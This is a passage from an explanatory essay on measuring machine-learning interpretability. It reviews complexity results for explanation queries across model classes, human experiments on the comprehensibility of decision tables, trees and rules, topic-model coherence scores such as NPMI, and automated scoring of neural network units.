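- **Minimum change required.** What is the smallest number of inputs whose change would reverse the decision? For her it is one, since either a lower debt figure or a longer time in her job would be enough.
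- **Minimum sufficient reason.** What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? For her it is the high debt and the new job. Together they lead to rejection regardless of her missed payments, and no single answer of hers guarantees it.
- **Count completions.** If only some inputs are known, how many combinations of the others lead to approval? Given a high debt figure and nothing else, one combination out of four does, a long-held job with few missed payments.

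A computer could answer all of these queries by trying every combination of inputs, but each extra input doubles the number of combinations. In complexity theory, a query counts as fast if some method always answers it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. NP-complete and coNP-complete queries have no such method unless a widely held conjecture, P ≠ NP, is false. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete queries are harder than these, and that #P-complete counting queries are harder still.

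| Query | Trees and decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Trees are more interpretable than networks on all three queries. Linear models are more interpretable than networks on minimum changes and sufficient reasons, and equally interpretable on counting. Neither trees nor linear models are more interpretable overall, because linear models are better on sufficient reasons, trees are better on counting, and minimum changes are fast to compute for both.

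Suppose a linear model gives 40 points for savings, 30 for a steady job and 10 for a guarantor, and approves at 50. An applicant with all three has 80 points. A computer finds the minimum change by removing the largest contribution first. Without the 40 points for savings, the applicant has only 40 and is rejected. The computer finds the minimum sufficient reason by keeping the largest contributions until they guarantee approval, which here takes savings and a steady job. Both methods work because each input makes a fixed contribution to the total.

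In a tree, an input's effect depends on the answers to other questions, so the computer can't rank the inputs this way and may have to search a huge number of sets to find the smallest sufficient one. Counting the combinations that lead to approval is easy, though, because each leaf covers a known number of combinations. With three yes-or-no inputs, a leaf reached after two questions covers two combinations, and a leaf reached after three covers one. The bank's tree has one approving leaf of each kind, so three of the eight combinations lead to approval.

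Finding a sufficient reason is even harder for a neural network. There are many candidate sets, and checking whether even one of them is sufficient is coNP-complete, while the same check is fast for trees and linear models.

The result that counting is hard for linear models depends on weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in most points systems, a computer can count quickly by keeping a table of the possible totals and the number of ways to reach each one. For a bank that scores applicants this way, trees therefore lose their one advantage over linear models. Barceló and colleagues also prove that a computer can approximate the count efficiently for linear models with any weights but, under standard assumptions, not for neural networks.

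Barceló and colleagues found some support for the belief that shallow networks are easier to interpret than deep ones. Assuming a further conjecture, they proved that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 layers for the minimum-change query. They limited the number of digits in each weight and used a finer classification than the table's, which is too coarse because the queries are already hard for networks with only a few layers. The proof doesn't show that 6-layer networks are more interpretable than 7-layer ones.

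### Explaining a whole model

All three queries concern one decision or one partly known case. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied versions that concern the whole model. A set of inputs is globally sufficient if knowing them always determines the decision, for every possible applicant. The difficulty of finding the smallest such set differs sharply from the difficulty for one decision:

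| Class | Smallest sufficient set for one decision | Smallest sufficient set for the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Trees and decision diagrams | NP-complete | Fast |
| Linear models | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Neural networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

On this query, linear models are easier to explain than trees one decision at a time, but harder to explain as a whole. As whole models, they are also no easier to explain than neural networks.

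For trees and networks, the task is easier for a whole model than for a single decision, because a single decision can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets, while a whole model has only one. Bassan and colleagues prove that this one set consists of every input that matters in at least one case, so a computer can check the inputs one by one instead of searching through sets.

Checking whether one input can ever change the decision can still be hard in a linear model. Suppose the points system above has a fourth input, worth 1 point. It can change the decision only if the others add up to exactly 49. They are worth 40, 30 and 10, so they never do, and the fourth input is irrelevant. With hundreds of inputs and large, irregular weights, deciding whether some combination adds up to a given total is the subset sum problem, which is known to be hard. For a single applicant, there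 is no need to search for a combination because her points are already given.

### Rule sets and combined models

Rule sets do surprisingly badly by this standard. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) compares trees with rule sets and ordered rule lists. For a single tree, a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed, although finding the smallest one is hard. For rule sets and ordered lists, finding a reason from which nothing can be removed is already hard, even if every rule is short.

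In a tree, the computer only has to look at the leaves that remain possible. In a rule set, many short rules can together cover all the remaining cases even though no single rule does, and checking whether they do is a standard hard problem in logic. But the tree can be much larger, as with the earlier policy that took ten rules but a tree with 2,047 leaves. A computer can explain the tree quickly, relative to its size, because the tree spells out the combinations that the rules leave implicit, which also makes it long for a person to read.

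Random forests and other ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, are even harder to interpret. According to Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, ensembles of trees or of linear models fall into the same categories as neural networks on all three main queries. Making the individual models small doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from combining them.

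Reducing the number of models helps with trees but not with linear models. Two linear models are enough to make minimum changes hard to find. If one requires a total of at least 49 and the other a total of at most 49, both vote yes only when the total is exactly 49, so finding a minimum change again involves the subset-sum problem. With trees, a computer can go through the combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees with 20 leaves each have 8,000 combinations, which can be checked almost instantly, but 100 such trees have 20^100. Finding minimum changes and counting are therefore fast when the number of trees is fixed, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is still hard, as it is for one tree.

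The results also depend on which cases an explanation has to cover. A sufficient reason must hold for all combinations of the other inputs, including combinations that never occur, such as an image that looks like neither of the digits a model was trained to recognise. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) analysed explanations that only have to cover realistic cases, as judged by a second model. They found that this second model largely determines how hard an explanation is to compute. Finding a sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed is fast for a decision tree on its own, but NP-hard if a neural network has to filter the cases, which removes much of the tree's advantage over networks.

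A computer scientist can therefore rank classes of model on one scale, but only after choosing a query, deciding whether it concerns one case or the whole model, and specifying which cases count. Neural networks never rank above trees on the three main queries, but the order of trees and linear models depends on these choices. Readers' different purposes create the same difficulty for a universal definition. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a scale that doesn't depend on specific queries as a challenge for future research.

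### Ease for a computer and ease for a person

Barceló and colleagues compare their definition with common beliefs about which models are interpretable. The definition matches those beliefs fairly well, but the beliefs come from researchers' experience, not from experiments. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition measures what people understand.

The experiment by Friedler and colleagues allows a rough comparison because it used the same three classes. People did worst with networks, as the theory would suggest. But they were asked to calculate an output and to recalculate it after a small change, and a computer does both quickly for every class. Complexity theory therefore predicts no difference between the classes on either task, yet people's results differed a great deal. They also did clearly better with trees than with logistic regression, whereas in the theory trees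 are easier for some questions and logistic regression for others. In a direct test, people would have to find minimum changes and sufficient reasons in models of each class.

Another reason to expect a mismatch is that the theory measures a computer's effort relative to the size of the model, so an enormous model can still count as easy. For a committee of 41, the majority policy needs 41 weights as a linear model and about 538 billion leaves as a tree. Counting completions is "fast" for the tree in the sense that the time grows in line with the number of leaves. A decision diagram needs only 441 tests, so the results for diagrams are more meaningful here than those for trees.

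At the other extreme, the theory can't rank the bank's tree and network, since a computer can answer any of the queries about either one with eight checks. The results describe how difficulty grows across a class as models get larger, and they concern its worst cases, which may be rare in practice.

If no fast method exists for finding sufficient reasons in large networks, people don't have one either, unless they can do something that a computer can't imitate. But a fast method doesn't guarantee that people will understand the result. For example, a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason for the output of a tree that splits on single pixels, but that reason might be a list of nine pixels, which would mean little to anyone.

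Based on their work on ensembles, Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones, because a computer can explain them more efficiently. Someone who wanted to read the trees might find even one deep tree too long. But the rejected applicant doesn't need to read any trees if the bank's software can reliably tell her the smallest change that would get her the loan.

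## Whether the scores predict what people understand

A structural score works as a proxy for interpretability if people do better with models that have better scores. They may answer faster, make fewer mistakes or like the model more, and a score can predict one of these without predicting the others. Researchers have compared scores with people's responses for rules and trees, for the groups of words that topic models find in documents, and for the internal features of neural networks.

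### The same policy as a table, a tree and a set of rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) reports one of the earlier experiments. It compared decision tables, yes-or-no decision trees, ordinary rules, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several inputs (such as "20*m* + *d* is above 70"). Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked whether a statement was consistent with a model, and decided whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and confidence.

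Decision tables did significantly better than the other formats on all three measures, and the students also voted them the easiest to use. The bank's policy looks like this as a decision table:

| Missed payments | Debt figure | Time in job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | any | any | Reject |
| 0 to 2 | 40 or below | any | Approve |
| 0 to 2 | above 40 | under two years | Reject |
| 0 to 2 | above 40 | two years or more | Approve |

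The table contains the same nine conditions as the rules extracted from the bank's tree, so counting conditions gives both the same score. But the experiment suggests that beginners would find the table easier. One likely reason is that each input always appears in the same column, so a reader knows where to look.

### Counting leaves and counting questions

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues later looked more closely at size within one format, the classification tree. For *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), they wrote an online survey of 98 questions about small trees, with 3 to 11 leaves, that sort animals into classes such as mammals and insects. Of the 69 people who took part, 52 finished: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and seven other computing specialists. Four of the survey's tasks had right and wrong answers.

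| Task | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say which properties would have to change to put it in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find the unusual property that some members of a class have | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

The participants also rated how comprehensible 11 of the trees were. For these small trees, the number of leaves closely predicted the average ratings, with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.88 for the total number of nodes and only 0.57 for the depth of the tree.

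It was a weaker predictor of how quickly they answered, which depended most on the depth of the leaf they had to reach. In the bank's tree, for example, an applicant with three missed payments gets a decision after one question, while the rejected applicant gets hers after three. When people classified animals, a deeper leaf made them significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons. Extra leaves elsewhere in the tree had less effect, and hardly any on easy questions. Neither the depth of the leaf nor the number of leaves affected accuracy on this task, since nearly everyone answered correctly. On the other tasks, people tended to make more mistakes when they needed a deeper leaf, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

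These results support Lipton's distinction between a model's size and the work needed to produce one output. People looking for an unusual property had to search much more of the tree, and the number of leaves mattered nearly as much as depth on that task.

Piltaver and colleagues proposed two new scores that take depth into account. Each can give more weight to leaves that many cases reach. Suppose that of the bank's 100 applicants, 10 have three missed payments, 70 have fewer missed payments and low debts, and 20 must answer the third question. The average applicant then answers 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.1 questions. The better of the two scores adds up the number of branches at each question on the way to a leaf, so for a yes-or-no tree it is twice this average, or 4.2. With this weighting, its correlation with the ratings was 0.94, which is no improvement on counting leaves. But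 opinions about whole trees may be the wrong test for a score based on the work for a typical case. Such a score ought to predict how long people take, but the researchers didn't report that comparison.

Presentation can matter more than size. Participants compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one tree was much more comprehensible. On average, they preferred a tree with four leaves to one with ten by 1.92, a coloured diagram to a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.31, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. A leaf count doesn't measure the effect of the diagram or the names. Negative statements also slowed people down more than extra depth or extra leaves did, which fits Alonso and Magdalena's decision to penalise "not" in their fuzzy index.

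Experts found the unusual property 89 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for students, even though all the students had taken at least an introductory course in data mining.

### Longer rules, new concepts and repeated terms

Anyone who designs a score for rule sets must decide which kinds of complexity to penalise most. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied these kinds separately in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the results of 367, after excluding everyone who failed the practice questions and six people who took more than five minutes on a single question. The results therefore describe people who could already use such rules reasonably well.

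The rules concerned imaginary aliens, so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. Half the experiments were about which meals an alien would like and half about which medicines it needed. A typical rule was to recommend certain foods if the alien was calm, or if it was nodding and the weather was sunny. People had to choose a recommendation that fitted the rules, check an existing one, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would make a recommendation right or wrong.

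The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to reach a correct answer. Of the two figures, one is for meals and the other for medicines.

| Change to the rules | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| Concepts defined separately by name, not written out in the rules | 7.9 to 13 seconds |
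| One more repetition of the same terms | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds |

Both effects of new concepts were statistically significant for meals and for medicines. The effects of extra lines and terms were significant for only one of the two subjects (the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which), and the effect of repetition was significant for neither. A score that gives every condition the same weight therefore doesn't reflect that new concepts were the hardest kind of complexity for people in this experiment.

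Counting conditions can even favour the version that people take longer to use. Suppose the bank had three rules that each mentioned applicants with debts above 40 percent and a new job. Written out in full, that phrase takes six conditions. If the bank instead defined such applicants as "stretched", it would need five: two for the definition and one in each rule. But people in the experiment took longer when they had to look up a named concept. Lage and colleagues, who had expected the opposite, suggest that separate definitions made the rules harder to scan, and that highlighting might help.

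I would expect practice to matter here as well: a clerk who used the word "stretched" every day would soon stop looking it up.

 The aliens changed with every question, so participants had no chance to learn a concept and reuse it.

None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder rules probably slowed them down instead of causing more mistakes. Accuracy did vary by task, with people making more errors on questions about changed situations than when they chose a recommendation themselves. Their ratings of how easy the rules were tended mostly to track response time. These ratings may be a poor measure of understanding, because workers on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish quickly.

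*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes very similar experiments with similar results. Each new concept added 8.4 seconds for meals and 4.6 for medicines, and accuracy again changed little. The two papers are too closely related to count as independent evidence.

People do seem to be less accurate with larger models when they have to do arithmetic. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's weights predicted its output better when it had two inputs than when it had eight. This may be because arithmetic gives people more chances to make mistakes than following rules does. Following rules is mostly looking things up, and a longer list takes longer to search but doesn't make each step harder. This explanation is at best incomplete, though, because the operation counts of Friedler and colleagues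 clearly predicted accuracy only among trees.

### Why people may prefer a longer rule

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes comprehensibility from plausibility, two properties that researchers often combine. A model is more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. A rule that predicts the same outcome for everybody is perfectly comprehensible, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

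Earlier studies had disagreed about the effect of model size, partly because they measured different things. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues found that people became slower, less accurate and less confident as models grew, though the relationship was weaker in parts of their study. The same year, Allahyari and Lavesson asked students which of two models was easier to understand. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students favoured larger models for labour, a subject they knew something about, and smaller ones for contact lenses, a subject they didn't know. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that listed the evidence for and against a diagnosis from every available input.

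Fürnkranz and colleagues tested plausibility directly with 158 pairs of rules, each made up of a short rule and a long one that applied to a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible by its smell alone. The long rule required a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada made 1,002 judgments about which rule in a pair was more plausible.

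The results below are Kendall rank correlations. A positive value means people tended to prefer longer rules, and 0 means length made no difference.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Correlation | Correlation after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Films | 32 | −0.01 | not reported |

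People significantly preferred longer rules about mushrooms and cities, but length had no significant effect on their preferences for rules about traffic accidents and films.

The last column comes from a second experiment, which tested whether people had misread the word "and". In a rule, each extra condition narrows the group of cases. In ordinary English, "she invited friends and colleagues" usually means she invited both groups, so "and" makes the party larger. Someone who reads a rule that way will think a longer rule covers more cases. The researchers added test questions in which one rule had conditions that no case could meet all at once, and kept only the people who noticed.

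The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but mostly remained for mushrooms. The check also changed who took part. On the mushroom questions, 44 percent of people failed the new quiz, compared with 13 percent before, so the second group may have been more careful readers in general.

A third experiment told people how well each rule had worked. One rule about films was right for 518 of the 995 films it covered, or 52 percent. A longer one was right for 29 of 55, or 53 percent. The shorter rule has far more evidence behind it, and a difference of one percentage point means almost nothing with only 55 films. Yet people's preferences followed the percentage (with a correlation of 0.24), not the number of films. Longer rules often cover fewer cases but fit them more closely, so showing people the percentages could make longer rules more attractive.

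These findings are evidence against using a rule's brevity to predict whether people will accept it. They don't show that people understand longer rules better, because nobody in the experiments had to apply a rule to a new case. If interpretability means how well a person can understand a model, then preferring a rule that lists four properties of a mushroom to a rule that lists one is weak evidence about interpretability.

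### Topic models and the word that doesn't belong

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents. Each group is called a "topic", and researchers use topics to explore archives too large to read. The model doesn't name its topics, so a topic is useful only if a person can recognise a theme in it.

In 2009, Chang and co-authors introduced word intrusion, a test of whether people can see what a topic's words have in common. A person sees several of the topic's most typical words, mixed with one word from a different topic, and has to pick the intruder. In the list "painting, paintings, casualties, painter, literary, poems", most people would pick "casualties". If the topic's words have no common theme, people can only guess.

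*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes how this test changed the field. Researchers had previously scored topic models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the words in documents it hasn't seen. Chang and co-authors found that models that scored better on perplexity tended to produce topics that people found less coherent.

Researchers then looked for an automatic score that agreed with human judgment, and most settled on normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. It measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance. For words *a* and *b*,

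NPMI = log[*P*(*a*, *b*) ÷ (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))] ÷ −log *P*(*a*, *b*)

where *P*(*a*) is the share of short passages that contain *a*, and *P*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both. Suppose "station" and "railway" each occur in 1 percent of passages. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.01 percent, and NPMI would be 0. If they occur together in 0.1 percent, ten times as often, NPMI is log 10 ÷ log 1,000, or one third. If they only ever occur together, it is 1. The topic's score combines the figures for every pair of its top words.

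In 2014, Lau and co-authors reported that NPMI agreed with both intrusion tests and direct ratings, especially when they averaged the results over all of a model's topics. Developers of topic models then largely stopped testing with people. Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 papers that introduced topic models based on neural networks. All of them claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had tested this systematically with people. Three-quarters didn't state which collection of documents they used to calculate the score, although this choice affects how well the score agrees with human judgment.

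### A score that worked for older models

The experiments behind NPMI had used older, purely statistical topic models. Hoyle and colleagues repeated the comparison with one such model and two neural ones. They fitted each model to Wikipedia articles and to *New York Times* stories, and took 50 topics from each model for each collection. At least 15 online workers judged every topic, either by finding an intruder or by rating on a three-point scale how related the words were.

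One of the neural models, D-VAE, clearly scored highest on NPMI, with the older model second. The human results were much less clear, since D-VAE did better on the intrusion test but the older model got higher ratings. Across all the models, people found the intruder between 70 and 80 percent of the time, and average ratings fell between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3.

NPMI was somewhat useful for judging individual topics, as its rank correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.17 to 0.48. But researchers mainly use it to decide which of two models is better. To test this use, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. Between 31 and 48 percent of the differences that were significant under NPMI did not appear in people's judgments. For an alternative score, C_v, the lowest such rate was 19 percent.

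Individual topics help to explain the disagreement.

| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| earns, otc, qtr, nyse, outst | 0.56 | 77% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, kitchen, broker | 0.30 | 23% |
| medicaid, hospitals, uninsured, patients | 0.13 | 96% |
| city, mayor, county, governor | 0.09 | 100% |

The words in the last two rows are obviously related, but writers may not often use them within ten words of each other, the distance usually used to calculate NPMI. The first row consists of abbreviations from company earnings reports, which nearly always occur together. Many people don't know them, though, and their average rating was only 1.6 out of 3. D-VAE produced many such specialised topics. People said they were familiar with its words about 70 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for the other two models. When the researchers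 left out answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose considerably, though NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

The second row shows a problem with the human test instead. Few people saw what "taxes" had to do with "bedroom", but the topic accurately describes the newspaper's property listings, and someone who knew the archive would probably recognise it. A score that agreed perfectly with online workers could therefore still be wrong for a historian. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that researchers have to consider who will read the topics and what for.

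In *ProxAnn* (2025), Hoyle and other co-authors used a test closer to how people use topics. They asked people to read documents from a topic, work out what the documents had in common, and decide which others belonged with them. The best language models they tried agreed with people about as well as another person did, so they proposed using these models as a substitute for human judges. Unlike the developers who adopted NPMI for neural models, they had first checked the substitute on the kinds of model they wanted to compare.

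### What activates a unit in a neural network

Researchers use similar tests on the internal parts of neural networks. A network that classifies images contains thousands of units, each of which computes a number from the image. To understand a unit, researchers try to work out which images make its number high.

In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how well people can predict what activates a unit in a network. A person sees some images that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right half the time. After collecting more than 130,000 answers about nine networks, the researchers found that none of the newer networks was easier to understand in this way than GoogLeNet, from 2014. Larger networks were neither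 easier nor harder to understand than smaller ones, so the number of weights would have predicted the results poorly.

In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced human participants with a computed measure of how similar two images look. The resulting score agreed well with the earlier human answers. They also used it to predict which other units people would find easy or hard, and a new experiment with people supported the predictions, which is stronger evidence than a correlation with old data. They then applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 networks, far more than people could test.

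*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (OpenAI, 2023) introduced a different kind of automatic score for language models. One language model writes a short description of a unit, such as "references to films", based on passages that activate it. A model then uses only that description to predict how strongly the unit will respond to each word of other passages. The closer the predictions are to the real responses, the higher the score. Of the 307,200 units in the network studied, a little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

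Such a score measures how well a description predicts a unit's activity, but a description can do this well and still tell a person little about the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues used a common method to split the internal activity of language models into simpler features. They applied it to trained models and to models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the automatic scores were similar for both. A feature might respond reliably to a particular word because the word is in the input. A reader could predict that feature's activity perfectly without learning anything about how a trained model produces its answers.

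### When a score needs a new experiment

For rules and trees, the choice of score should depend on the task. The depth of the relevant leaf best predicts how quickly someone can look up one decision, while the number of leaves matters more for judging or searching a whole tree. For unfamiliar rule sets, a score should add more for a new concept than for an extra line. There is much less evidence that any of these counts predicts people's accuracy, and no evidence that a low count makes people accept a rule.

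Even these conclusions cover a narrow range of model sizes. Piltaver and colleagues tested trees with at most 11 leaves, and Lage and colleagues tested rule sets with at most ten lines, not counting definitions. But researchers use the same counts to compare models with hundreds or thousands of rules. At about one second per line, a set of 1,000 rules would add roughly 17 minutes to each question, and most people would give up or guess long before then.

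Researchers also need a new experiment for a new class of model. Some neural topic models, for example, had NPMI scores well above the range in which Lau and co-authors had compared the score with human judgment. A new experiment is also needed when the task, the way of displaying the model, or the readers are new. Experts and students, for instance, differed a lot on the harder questions about trees.

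Even if the readers and the class of model stay the same, developers who choose models by their scores may end up with ones that score well without helping anyone. Hoyle and colleagues selected the versions of their three topic models that had the highest NPMI, as developers commonly do, and people's judgements of which model was best still didn't match the score's ranking. Similarly, a computer that searches thousands of rule sets for the one with the fewest conditions could select one with obscure inputs. The models selected this way therefore most need testing with people, even if the score matches people's judgements of ordinary models.
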